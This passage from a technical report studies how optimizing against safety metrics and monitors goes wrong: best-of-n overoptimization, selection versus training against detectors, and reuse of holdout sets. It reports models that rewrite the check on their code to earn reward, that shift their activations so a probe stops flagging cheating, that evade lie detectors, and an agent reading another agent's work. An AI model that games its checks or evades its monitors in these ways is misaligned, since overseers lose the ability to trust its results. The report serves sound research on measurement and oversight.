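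Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M but not on K. Instead of training a model by reinforcement learning, they gave higher-scoring answers more weight, to imitate what ideal training with a KL penalty would produce. This gave almost the same fits as best-of-n. They chose the best n using the gold score, which a team cannot do in practice, so their gains are upper limits.

Training used 600 answers per prompt, but the tests used 8,192, so a flaw that occurs in one answer in 10,000 would appear in the tests for about 56% of prompts.

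### Searches checked against correct answers

In mathematics and logic, researchers can check directly whether an answer is correct, so they don't need a gold model. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a 3-billion-parameter model write up to 512 answers to each question and used a reward model to choose among them. They also tried penalizing unusual answers. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal response to typical answers, and used the network's prediction error to measure how unusual an answer was. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

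| Questions | Reward model, best n | Reward model, n = 512 | With penalty, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| Mixed reasoning (BigBench-Hard) | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

Overoptimization occurred on all three sets, and on the last it eliminated nearly all the correct answers. The penalty removed much of the damage. On the two harder sets, however, picking the most typical answer without the reward model worked better than combining the two.

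Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain when such a decline occurs. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. If the scores are normal, and correct answers have the higher average but wrong answers the larger SD, accuracy first rises and then falls, because in a long search the spread matters more than the average. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

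n* = exp((difference in averages)²/(2 × (difference in SDs)²))

Suppose correct answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones and have an SD of 1. If the SD of wrong answers is 1.2, n* is about 270,000. At 1.3 it is about 260, and at 1.5 it is 7. A small error in estimating that SD can therefore change the safe length of a search a thousandfold.

Yano and colleagues used several leading reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, which is the condition for accuracy to decline as n, the number of answers searched, grows. The paper also proposes a stopping rule that needs no correctness labels. The rule fits two bell curves to the scores and treats the higher-scoring curve as the correct answers. It helped on problems where accuracy declined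 with n, but did not raise accuracy where a longer search kept helping.

Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, as n grows, the average target either moves in one direction only or changes direction exactly once. This holds if the target itself changes direction at most once as the score rises, but they state it for any bounded, non-negative target, which is too broad. Suppose that the target is 0 for the lowest-scoring 90% of answers, 1 from there to the 99.9th percentile, 0 from there to the 99.999th, and 1 above that. The highest-scoring of n answers then has an average target of 0.95 at n = 50, 0.06 at n = 5,000 and nearly 1 at n = 1,000,000. The theorem would make it simpler to decide when to stop searching, but without the condition on the target, a first decline doesn't prove that a longer search would keep making the average worse.

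Khalaf and colleagues also studied *soft best-of-n*, an earlier method that picks a candidate at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be picked. In one test, they made the proxy wrong about only the top 5% of answers. From n ≈ 50 onwards, soft selection with a well-chosen strength scored about 10% higher on the target than picking the answer the proxy scored highest. Choosing that strength requires measurements of the target, which safety teams often lack.

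### A test with a safety score

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, made safety part of the metric. A model that turns camera images and instructions into movements of a robot arm proposed up to 75 actions at a time. A checker simulated each action and gave it a combined score for task progress and safety, such as not touching a simulated human hand. They then added known errors to the checker, such as 10 centimetres of noise in the predicted positions of objects.

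With a perfect checker, increasing the number of actions from 1 to 75 cut the share of episodes with a safety violation from 10.3% to 4.5%. With the faulty checkers, the share fell only to 9.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. Safety got worse in some tasks. In the hardest tasks involving human hands, violations rose from 10% to 18% as the number of actions increased from 30 to 75 under one kind of checker error. Khattar and colleagues picked these tasks because they showed the effect, so the figures are also subject to the winner's curse.

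One measurement used a rule that first discards every action the checker labels unsafe. Any unsafe action the rule still chooses is one the checker missed, so a safety filter that uses the same checker cannot remove it. In the same saved situations, the number of such choices rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75.

### From answers to research methods

In an automated search for safer models, a candidate is a whole method, the metric is usually a fixed benchmark, and an agent that learns from earlier results proposes the candidates. Each of these differences from the reward model experiments affects how far their findings apply.

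In two experiments, the candidates were whole machine-learning programs that agents wrote for data-science competitions. The agents saw validation scores, and their programs were judged on hidden test data. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) first let agents report their own scores. The chosen programs ranked at the 57th percentile of human entrants after 24 hours and the 56th after 72. When a separate program scored every candidate on the same hidden data, the rank rose from the 72nd to the 76th percentile over the same period, and the chosen program stayed about 4 points below the best one available. *AIRA2* attributes the earlier stagnation mostly to lucky data splits and to bugs, some of which produced perfect scores.

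A longer search therefore doesn't necessarily lower performance on the target. But the validation and test data came from the same source, so a fixed evaluation had almost no systematic error. A benchmark for deception differs from deception in real use much more than the validation data differed from the test data, so the reward-model results are the better guide to selecting experiments on such a benchmark.

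Inconsistent scoring also makes it harder to pick the right candidate. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, had agents make independent attempts and kept the one with the best self-reported validation score. The chosen attempt ranked 6.8 percentile points below the best one. When one agent worked in a single long session, the shortfall was 1.9 points, presumably because it reused the same validation procedure throughout. Both figures somewhat overstate the shortfall, since "best" means the highest test score, which is partly luck.

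The dependence on data carries over well to benchmarks, where questions take the place of comparisons. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, a coding agent tried 34 methods for predicting a model's score on 107 tasks from 32 of them. It could check each method against only six models. The error on those six fell from 2.43 points to 0.01, but the error on a seventh rose from 3.90 to 4.00, so almost all of the apparent progress came from fitting the six.

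Agents did much better with thousands of validation examples. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) found little overfitting on eight datasets when agents saw only the scores. When agents could read the validation data and were told to do whatever it took to maximize the score, 38 of 102 saved models scored over 10% better on validation than on unseen data.

The KL formula carries over worst, because it assumes independent candidates from a fixed source. A search over 150 independent methods amounts to 4.0 nats, but an agent that learns changes what it proposes, as reinforcement learning does, and can move much further from its starting point with the same n. In Hambardzumyan and colleagues' experiment, independent attempts levelled off at the 65th percentile, while agents that built on one another's programs reached the 76th. Learning also removes a limit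 in plain best-of-n, where a flawed type of candidate can be at most n times as common among winners as among all candidates. If an agent finds a flaw that earns a high score, it can propose that flaw repeatedly.

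## Selecting on a metric compared with training on it

Developers can use a safety score to choose between finished models, as an automated search does, or to train a model by adjusting its weights to raise the score. Gao and colleagues found that selection and training had broadly similar effects at equal proxy scores, but their candidates were single answers to a prompt. When the candidates are whole training methods, there is a good theoretical argument that selection does less damage than training. The argument depends on each candidate being a fresh attempt, which is often not the case in an automated search.

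### The argument from Bayes' rule

Many researchers warn against training a model on a detector of misbehaviour, because the model may learn to hide the misbehaviour instead of giving it up. In 2025 Matt MacDermott argued that using the detector for selection is very different. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 essay on this debate, summarises the argument. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.)

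Suppose a lab has a long list of training ideas, and 90% of the resulting models are misaligned. The lab also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. When a misaligned model fails, some small change to its weights would make it pass while leaving it misaligned.

The lab could test each finished model, throw away the failures and try again with another idea. Out of 100 models, 10 are aligned and 9 of those pass. The other 90 are misaligned, and 9 of those pass too. The lab therefore needs 5.6 attempts on average to get a model that passes, and that model is aligned half the time.

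Alternatively, the lab could change the training objective to penalize failing the test. Training moves the weights in small steps, and a misaligned model can most easily avoid the penalty through a small change that evades the test. Nearly every model then passes, but still about 10% are aligned.

The 50% follows from Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of aligned models/pass rate of misaligned models)

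Here that is 1/9 × 0.9/0.1 = 1, or even odds. It doesn't matter how easy the test is to evade, because nothing in the procedure pushes a model towards an evasion. The calculation assumes that every attempt is an independent draw from the same list.

The 10%, however, is an intuition about how gradient descent behaves. It assumes that the weights move to the nearest model that passes, and that if the starting model is misaligned, the nearest passing model is too. It also assumes that the penalty has no useful effect early in training, while the model's tendencies are still forming. Any of these assumptions could be false for a particular test.

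MacDermott's lab also accepts the first model that passes, which limits how hard it selects. Keeping only the 18% of models that pass gives a KL divergence of ln(1/0.18) ≈ 1.7 nats, about the same as picking the best of 14, no matter how many models fail first. A team that keeps the highest scorer out of 1,000 selects much harder. If the test has heavy-tailed errors, a very high score can be weaker evidence of alignment than an ordinary pass, so the 50% figure doesn't carry over to that kind of search.

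### Base rates, correlated ideas and weak tests

Training on a test may make it less informative, but it may also raise the share of models that are aligned. Suppose that share rises from 10% to 30%, and that afterwards 95% of aligned and 30% of misaligned models pass. The odds that a passing model is aligned are then 3/7 × 0.95/0.3 = 1.36, or a 58% chance. That is better than the 50% from selection alone, and the lab needs only two attempts on average. If training had raised the aligned share only to 20%, the chance would be 44% and selection alone would be better. Which approach is better depends on how much training raises the aligned share and how much less informative it makes the test.

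There is some reason to think the base rate can improve. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* points out that developers already train models on imperfect proxies, such as whether an answer looks good to a human or AI judge, and that the resulting models are mostly helpful and honest. The essay makes this argument tentatively, and critics reply that the remaining failures are the ones the judges can't see.

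Training on a test also makes it much less useful for evaluation, because almost every model will pass it afterwards. The essay therefore recommends training on some proxies and keeping others for evaluation. In MacDermott's example, passing a second test of the same quality would raise the chance that a model is aligned from 50% to 90%, but only if the second test's errors were unrelated to those of the first. A model that has learned to evade one test may evade a similar one without further training.

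The attempts are also probably not independent, because the ideas on a lab's list come from the same research community and may succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A lab that retries until something passes will then always end up with a model that passes, but that model will be aligned only 10% of the time, the same as with no test.

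In that case, the chance that the passing model is aligned depends heavily on how many attempts failed before it. If the first attempt passes, the chance is still 50%. If the first pass comes after three failures, the chance is about 1 in 730, because three failures in a row are very unlikely if every idea works. Real lists of ideas lie somewhere between this case and full independence, so each failure should lower the lab's confidence in the model that finally passes.

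Selection also achieves little when aligned models are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of models are aligned and they pass twice as often as misaligned ones, a model that passes has odds of 2 to 99 of being aligned, or about a 2% chance. Passing seven such tests would raise that to 56% if their errors were unrelated, but seven tests of the same behaviour would probably share many of their flaws. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* similarly argues that the more robust a detector is, the more useful it is to iterate or even train against it.

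### One large search or many small ones

MacDermott's lab starts over after every failure, whereas a team of agents usually builds on its best result so far. Suppose such a team can test 1,000 candidates in the sycophancy example. If it tests them all at once, the winner's score will be 3.24 SDs above the average. If it runs 100 rounds of ten, starting each round from the previous winner, it gains only 1.54 SDs per round. But these gains can add up to as much as 154 SDs if each new batch inherits the last winner's improvement and varies as much as the batch before.

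That total is impossible in this example, because one SD is 3.2 points and a model that caves 30% of the time can improve by at most 30 points. The variation must eventually run out, but the assumption may be roughly right for the first few rounds.

If every round uses new questions, only the target and the systematic error carry over from one round to the next, so the final score contains noise from the last round only. Noise can also build up if rounds share questions. The table compares the two kinds of search, in percentage points.

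| Search | Winner's score | Target | Systematic error | Noise | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 at once | 7.2 | 2.8 | 0.7 | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| 5 rounds of 10 | 14.5 | 9.6 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| 100 at once | 8.0 | 3.1 | 0.8 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| 10 rounds of 10 | 26.6 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 7.3 |

With the same 100 candidates, ten rounds of selection give about six times as much real improvement and systematic error as one large search. Most of the gap between score and actual safety in the large search is noise, but after ten rounds two thirds of it is systematic, so retesting the winner on fresh questions would remove only a third.

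Repeated selection is still the better search here, since the target rises four times as fast as the systematic error. Problems start if real improvements become harder to find while ways to raise the score without them remain plentiful. If the SD of true improvement falls from 2 points to 0.5 and the SD of systematic error stays at 1, each round of ten adds 0.15 points of real improvement and 0.6 points of systematic error.

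So far, true improvement and systematic error have been independent. They may not be, because some changes could raise the score by making the model worse, such as teaching it to ignore every objection. With these smaller SDs, if the correlation between the two is below −0.5, the target falls in every round even though the score keeps rising. A single search over normally distributed candidates would lose only a little safety under the same conditions, but the losses accumulate over many rounds.

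### When selection follows a gradient

If the changes between rounds are small enough, repeated selection becomes a form of gradient training. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* for a simple procedure. It adds a small random number to each weight of a neural network and keeps the change only if the network's loss (its error on the task) does not increase. It then repeats from whichever network it kept.

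For a small enough change, the effect on the loss depends only on how far the weights have moved along the gradient, the direction in which the loss changes fastest. If each random number has an SD of σ, the movement in that direction is normal with an SD of σ. Half of the changes go the wrong way and are undone, and the other half move the network by 0.8σ on average in the right direction. The average step is therefore

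σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.4σ

per attempt, straight down the gradient. Movement in all other directions averages zero over many runs, so in any one run it acts as noise. Whitelam and colleagues also analyse a rule that sometimes accepts a worse network. This gives ordinary gradient descent, with steps proportional to the steepness of the loss.

The same reasoning applies to best-of-n selection. When a team makes ten small random changes to a model and keeps the one with the best score, the model moves 1.54σ along the gradient on average if the test has no noise. Trying ten changes one after another and keeping each improvement moves the model about 4σ with the same number of tests. A search that updates its starting point more often follows the metric's gradient more closely, including the parts that come from the metric's flaws.

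Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, trained language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters this way. In each step, they make 30 copies of the model, add random noise to all the weights of each copy, and score the copies. Then they update the original model by

new weights = old weights + α × average of (standardized score × noise)

where α sets the size of the step. No single copy wins, because every copy contributes according to its score. On a puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach a target, this raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from 10.0% to 60.5%. The best reinforcement learning method they tried reached 32.5%. A procedure that uses nothing but scores can therefore train a language model very effectively.

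Selecting on a metric does not necessarily exploit its flaws as much as training on it does. When Qiu and colleagues trained models to give concise answers, reinforcement learning tended to exploit the reward unless they added a penalty, while their own method did not exploit it. They attribute this to their method scoring many slightly different models, so that a trick has to work across many of them to be rewarded. This is only one task, so it would be premature to expect the same of safety scores.

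MacDermott's lab is at the opposite extreme from these methods, since it makes large changes, inherits nothing and stops at the first pass. An automated search over training methods lies in between. An agent that writes a new method makes something like a fresh draw, while one that adjusts the learning rate or data mix of the current best method takes a small step from it. Agents can also read transcripts of failed tests and work out why a candidate lost points, so their changes are much better directed than random ones.

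### Training on the test inside a candidate

Selection can also involve training on the metric when a candidate method trains a model on data that resembles the test. To reduce sycophancy, for example, an agent might generate thousands of conversations in which a user wrongly objects to a correct answer, then train the model to keep its answer. The outer search only compares scores, but gradient descent within the candidate method optimizes an objective very close to the sycophancy test. Agents in automated studies have imitated benchmark formats in this way.

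Suppose that 30 of the 100 ideas on MacDermott's list train on data like this, and that all the models they produce pass the test but only 10% are aligned, the same share as for the other ideas. Of the 70 ordinary models, 12.6 pass on average, and 6.3 of those are aligned. All 30 of the others pass, and 3 are aligned. The chance that a passing model is aligned falls from 50% to 22%. With 5 such ideas instead of 30, it would be 41%.

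Picking the candidate with the highest score makes this worse. If training on similar data usually produces better scores than anything else on the list, a candidate trained that way will nearly always be selected, and the chance of alignment will be close to the base rate of 10%. In a repeated search, the selected data also becomes the starting point for later candidates.

Training on realistic examples can be a good way to teach a model to hold firm, so banning such data would also rule out useful methods. A better safeguard is to judge candidates on a test that differs in format and content from anything in their training data.

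### Experiments that use one detector in both ways

No experiment published up to late 2026 appears to test MacDermott's argument directly. A direct test would require training many models and discarding those that a detector flags, training a second group against the same detector, and then measuring both groups with a more reliable method. The closest experiments compare filtering and training within a single training run, or use one score for both best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning.

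The closest comparison is *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026). They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on programming problems. A loophole let the model replace the function that checked its program, so a wrong solution could earn full reward. Without monitoring, all ten training runs ended in this kind of cheating.

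They then applied the same monitors in two ways. With a *penalty*, a flagged answer lost as much reward as a correct solution would earn. With *screening*, the training algorithm ignored flagged answers when calculating rewards. Screening is a form of repeated selection, because at each of 400 steps the model learned only from the unflagged answers and then produced the next batch.

One monitor was a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. When Wong and colleagues used it as a penalty, the model first learned to cheat in ways the probe had missed from the start. Later, its activations shifted so that the probe no longer flagged cheating it would once have caught. Screening prevented this shift completely, but the model still learned to cheat in the ways the probe missed. The theory predicts both results for repeated selection, which doesn't push a model to hide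 what the monitor can detect but passes on whatever it can't. With a language model as judge, screening did no better than the penalty.

Even with perfect labels, screening failed to stop cheating from taking over in four of ten runs. The labels counted an answer as cheating only if it replaced the checking function and its solution was wrong. Answers that replaced the function but also solved the problem passed the screen and earned full reward, which strengthened the habit of replacing it. A search over training methods could fail in the same way if a harmful tendency accompanies something the test rightly rewards.

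The experiment also supports MacDermott's premise that training on a test does harm when the test is easy to evade. Wong and colleagues made artificial monitors by randomly flipping 10% or 30% of the correct labels. Used as penalties, these worked at least as well as real monitors of similar or higher accuracy, because random errors leave no pattern for the model to exploit. Under the 90% accurate monitor, cheating earned an average reward of 0.1 × 3.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.8. An honest attempt earned about 1.25, even though it succeeded only around 35% of the time.

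Real judges did have exploitable patterns. The share of cheating answers with explanations after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and the share with printed, labelled test results rose from 5% to 21%. The judge was slightly worse at catching answers with these features. The evasion also worked on judges not used in training. In three runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training dropped by 43%, and that of three others by 30% to 34%. A team that trains on one judge and evaluates with another should therefore not assume the two judges' errors are unrelated.

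Wong and colleagues also tested a medical chatbot that could earn partial reward for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. A probe used as a simple penalty didn't reduce this sycophancy. Switching to screening, lowering the probe's threshold so that it flagged more answers, and adding easier questions each helped, and together they reduced sycophancy to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In a third task, writing biographies without invented facts, screening made the results slightly worse.

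Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, found no sign of evasion when they used the same probes for selection and for training. They wanted Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, to correct or retract its own false claims. They trained the probes on the verdicts of a stronger model with web search to estimate whether a correction had worked. When they used the probes to pick the best of n corrections from the untrained model, the success rate kept rising up to n = 256. After they trained the model on the probes' scores for 360 steps, the probes ranked its corrections as well as before.

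The full system, with both training and best-of-32 selection, reduced false claims by 58%. Ten points of that came from the trained model making fewer false claims to begin with, and the rest from corrections. These numbers don't show whether training or selection exploits a probe more, because the study did not compare them at equal strength. The probes also read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model during training, so the model could not evade them by changing its own activations, as the model in the programming experiment did.

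Selection does not help if the score carries no information about the target. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments that picked the best of k outputs by a score and then trained a model on them. More selection did not make the models more aligned, and k = 1 (no selection) often did as well or better. In most settings, outputs with high and low scores were about equally likely to be misaligned. The changes in behaviour seem to have come from how the training data was generated.

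Training on a lie detector can make a model honest or teach it to evade the detector, depending on how accurate the detector is. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, gave human labellers a lie detector to use on pairs of honest and deceptive answers, in a setting where people preferred lies that went undetected. According to the summary in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, models trained by reinforcement learning lied more than 85% of the time when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies. They lied less than 25% of the time when it caught more than about 80%, or when a strong KL penalty kept them close to an honest original model.

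Models also stayed mostly honest when they learned from a fixed set of stored answers instead of generating new ones during training. These models cannot try new wordings against the detector, much as selecting once among finished candidates cannot refine a way to evade it. The two training methods differ in other ways too, so this result only indirectly supports keeping the detector away from anything that can adapt to it.

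## Reusing the same test set over many rounds

The repeated searches above used new questions in every round. Real searches rarely do, because good test questions are expensive, and most score every candidate on one fixed benchmark. Suppose the team in the sycophancy example runs five rounds of ten candidates on the same 400 questions, that all the measurement noise comes from how well a method happens to suit those questions, and that each new candidate inherits its parent's fit. The noise then accumulates over the rounds, as the target and the systematic error do, and adds about 2.5 points per round. The final winner scores 24.6 points, compared with 14.5 when every round has new questions, but its true improvement is 9.6 points in both cases.

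This is an extreme case. Part of the noise comes from randomness in the model's answers, which no candidate can inherit.

### How feedback ties candidates to the questions

A score is a fair estimate of how a candidate would do on other questions of the same kind only if the candidate doesn't depend on the questions in the test. A method that an agent wrote before anybody ran the test meets this condition. But if the agent then reads that method A scored well and writes method B as a variation on it, B depends on the questions even though the agent never saw one. With a different 400 questions, A might have scored badly and the agent might have written something else. Statisticians call this kind of work *adaptive data analysis*.

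The possible damage depends on how many different candidates the search could have produced. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that one candidate's score on m questions is off by more than ε to 2e^(−2ε²m). If the team fixes k candidates before the test, the chance that at least one score is off by that much is at most k times as large. Setting this chance to 5% gives

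ε = √(ln(40k)/(2m))

With m = 400 questions, the error ε is 10.2 points for k = 100 candidates and 12.7 points for k = 10,000. It grows only as the square root of (log k)/m.

With feedback, the list of candidates is no longer fixed. A test of 400 pass-or-fail questions has 401 possible scores, so an agent that bases each candidate on all earlier scores could see any of 401^k sequences of k scores. The bound has to cover the candidates that every sequence would lead to. The logarithm of 401^k is about 6k, so k now appears in the formula in place of ln k, and the error can grow as the square root of k/m. With 400 questions and more than about 130 candidates, the bound exceeds 100 points and guarantees nothing.

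*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives the general rule behind this count. If everything an agent has learned from the test fits into b bits, the agent has at most 2^b possible next steps, and the chance of a misleading result is at most 2^b times the chance for a single step fixed in advance. Most remedies therefore limit what the agent learns from each score.

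### Random guesses combined by majority vote

A simple attack shows that errors of order √(k/m) can occur. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a competitor who knows nothing about the subject and submits k lists of random yes-or-no answers. The competitor then discards every list that scores below 50% and answers each question by a majority vote of the rest.

On a test of 400 questions, random lists of answers score 50% on average with an SD of 2.5 points, and those that score at least 50% average about 52%. Each of these lists is therefore slightly more likely than not to be right on any given question. About half of the k lists remain, and their votes are independent, so a majority vote combines their small advantages. Its expected score is about Φ(0.56 × √(k/m)), where m is the number of questions and Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal draw is below x.

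| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54% | 54% | 50% |
| 100 | 56% | 61% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 58% | 81% | 50% |

The best single list shows the ordinary winner's curse, which grows very slowly with the number of submissions. The majority vote's error grows much faster because it uses the feedback from every submission. If the test had ten times as many questions, the competitor could produce the same error by submitting ten times as many lists.

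Blum and Hardt tried the attack on a simulated competition with 12,000 hidden labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. With scores reported to five decimal places, as on the competition platform Kaggle, the public score improved quickly while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed near 50%.

An agent can do something similar by accident if it tries a hundred small changes to a training method, keeps each one that seems to help, and combines them all. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst working in a similar way. The data had 10,000 variables and random labels, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new data. The analyst kept the variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both the training set and a held-out set of 10,000 examples, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out set.

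Heavy reuse of small tests is common. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of the ARC Prize, a reasoning competition, acknowledged that by 2024 they had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. Worst-case theory gives no guarantee against overfitting at that ratio of scores to tasks.

### The reusable holdout

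Dwork and colleagues propose a procedure called Thresholdout, which puts a program between the agent and the hidden questions. It works as follows:

1. The agent gets an open set of questions to develop on. The program keeps a second set of the same kind hidden.
2. For each candidate, the program computes the average score on both sets.
3. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, the program returns the score on the open set, so the agent learns only that the sets agree.
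4. If they differ by more, the program returns the hidden score with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The program also adds random noise to the threshold, so no single hidden question can change its answers much. This property, called *differential privacy*, keeps the agent from learning much about individual questions. An agent whose candidates rarely overfit the open set uses little of the budget and can check a number of candidates that grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set.

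In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout reported accuracies within about 4 points of the true 50%, matching the threshold the experimenters had chosen. When 20 of the variables did carry information about the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

The formal guarantee needs far more data than a safety test has. With the main theorem's constants, reporting scores for 100 candidates to within 3 points with 95% confidence takes about 15 million hidden questions, even with a budget of one. The simulation used much looser settings than the proof requires, so the evidence that the method works on tests of ordinary size is empirical.

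### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, is meant for leaderboards. It stores the best score so far. When a new candidate beats that score by more than a fixed margin, the Ladder rounds the new score to a multiple of the margin, then publishes and stores it. Otherwise it publishes the stored score again, and the competitor learns only that the candidate was not clearly better.

Scores run from 0% to 100%, so with a margin of 5 points there can be at most about 20 improvements, however many candidates the competitor submits. A list of when the improvements happened and what the new scores were describes the whole history, so there are far fewer possible histories than 401^k. Blum and Hardt prove that the error grows at most as the cube root of log(km)/m. This guarantee is also weak for small tests. For 100 candidates on 400 questions, no choice of margin brings the guaranteed error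 below 40 points.

In practice, Blum and Hardt set the margin to the standard error of the difference between the new candidate and the previous best on the same questions. They then repeated the majority-vote attack, combining only the lists that had set a new record. Each record makes the next one less likely, so k random lists produce only about log k records. The published score stayed within the error expected for the best of k random lists. The Ladder also gave nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own method on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition about photo quality, so it did little harm to honest competitors.

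For the sycophancy search, the margin would be roughly 1.5 to 2.3 points, depending on how often two candidates' answers differ. True improvements have an SD of 2 points, so the Ladder would miss many real gains.

Two later papers describe weaknesses in the Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of questions needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one competitor controls. Five agents that each have their own Ladder and share their results would therefore need about five times as many questions as a team with a single Ladder. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that exploits the published best score, and proposes publishing an estimate from randomly resampled data instead.

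### Less overfitting than the theory allows

Worst-case bounds imply that the most popular machine learning benchmarks should have become useless long ago. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two sets of labelled images that researchers had been tuning models on for almost ten years. They built new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could, then ran a decade's worth of models on them. Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower than on the original test set for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet.

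They divide such a drop into three parts:

old accuracy − new accuracy = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error

The adaptivity gap is the part of the drop caused by reusing the old test, and the distribution gap is the part caused by the new images being harder or easier on average. Sampling error was at most about 1 point on the 10,000 new ImageNet images, too small to explain the drop. Later models lost less than earlier ones, although reuse should have hurt them most because researchers had tuned them over more rounds. Each additional point on the old test corresponded to 1.1 additional points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. The models also ranked in almost the same order on both tests. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder and that overfitting to the old test probably contributed little.

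*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) similarly found little evidence of substantial overfitting when it compared the public and final rankings of 120 Kaggle competitions. Competitors could see their public scores throughout, but a separate test set, used only once, decided the final ranking.

Two things could explain this. Blum and Hardt point out that researchers who use a test only to check whether their latest model clearly beats the previous best are in effect following the Ladder. Competing models also tend to make the same mistakes, so the effective number of candidates is smaller than the number submitted.

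Bertran and colleagues tested another explanation, that successful methods are simple to describe. A short description has no room for details about particular test questions. AI agents suit this experiment because a fresh agent has no information about earlier runs except what is in its prompt. One agent searched for good models on each of the eight datasets and saw only validation scores. Another compressed each of the best methods into a prompt of at most 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A third, with access to the training data but not the validation data, then tried to rebuild the model from that prompt.

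The rebuilt model came within 5% of the original, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. With an empty prompt, the third agent only matched the first attempt of the original search, so the short prompts carried useful information. For one language model with about 30 unusual design choices, 16 tokens were enough, but performance fell sharply at 8.

They also replaced the score shown to the searching agent with a single bit indicating whether the new model beat the best so far. On all eight datasets, these agents did as well as agents that saw full scores, or slightly better. One-bit feedback also makes the guarantee much tighter. With 5,000 questions, 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, every improvement's score is within 2.4 to 4.7 points of its true value with 95% confidence. A sharper version for classification tasks gave intervals of 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the measured errors were 0.0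 to 1.9 points. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses similarly restricted feedback to build a promotion rule with a statistical guarantee.

Rebuilding a model from a short prompt can also reveal overfitting. When Bertran and colleagues pushed agents to exploit the validation data, rebuilding from a 128-token prompt failed for all 38 overfitted models and for 6 of the other 64.

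Their guarantee for short prompts is much weaker than the one for one-bit feedback. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 questions, it bounds accuracy only to within about 20 points for a 32-token prompt, and it covers the rebuilt model rather than the original. Both guarantees assume that the agent learns about the test only through the channel the experimenters control, but a language model may have seen the test data during training. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) reports a different leak, in which an agent read another agent's unfinished solution through a shared version-control database. The paper recommends using a fresh copy of the code for every run and checking any memory that persists between runs.

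### AIRA2 and inconsistent scoring

Earlier studies of research agents found that results on unseen data got worse during long searches, and attributed this to overfitting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues at Meta tested that explanation with AIRA2, in which eight agents, each with its own graphics processor, improve on one another's programs. The system worked on 30 Kaggle competitions for 72 hours each, with three runs per competition.

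Before each search, they randomly divided the labelled data into three fixed parts. The agents trained on 80% of it. A separate program scored every candidate on another 10%, whose labels the agents could not see, and returned only the score. They kept the last 10% out of the search and used it only to choose the final program. Every candidate was therefore scored on the same examples with the same code, but a fifth of the labelled data could not be used for training.

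When the system ran without this protocol for comparison, the agents chose their own validation data and reported their own scores. Between 24 and 72 hours, their average percentile rank went from 56.8 to 56.3, while with the protocol it rose from 71.8 to 76.0.

The standard errors are about 4 points, so self-scoring agents stayed level over the last 48 hours rather than getting worse. The fixed evaluation led by 15 points after one day and almost 20 after three, much more than the uncertainty.

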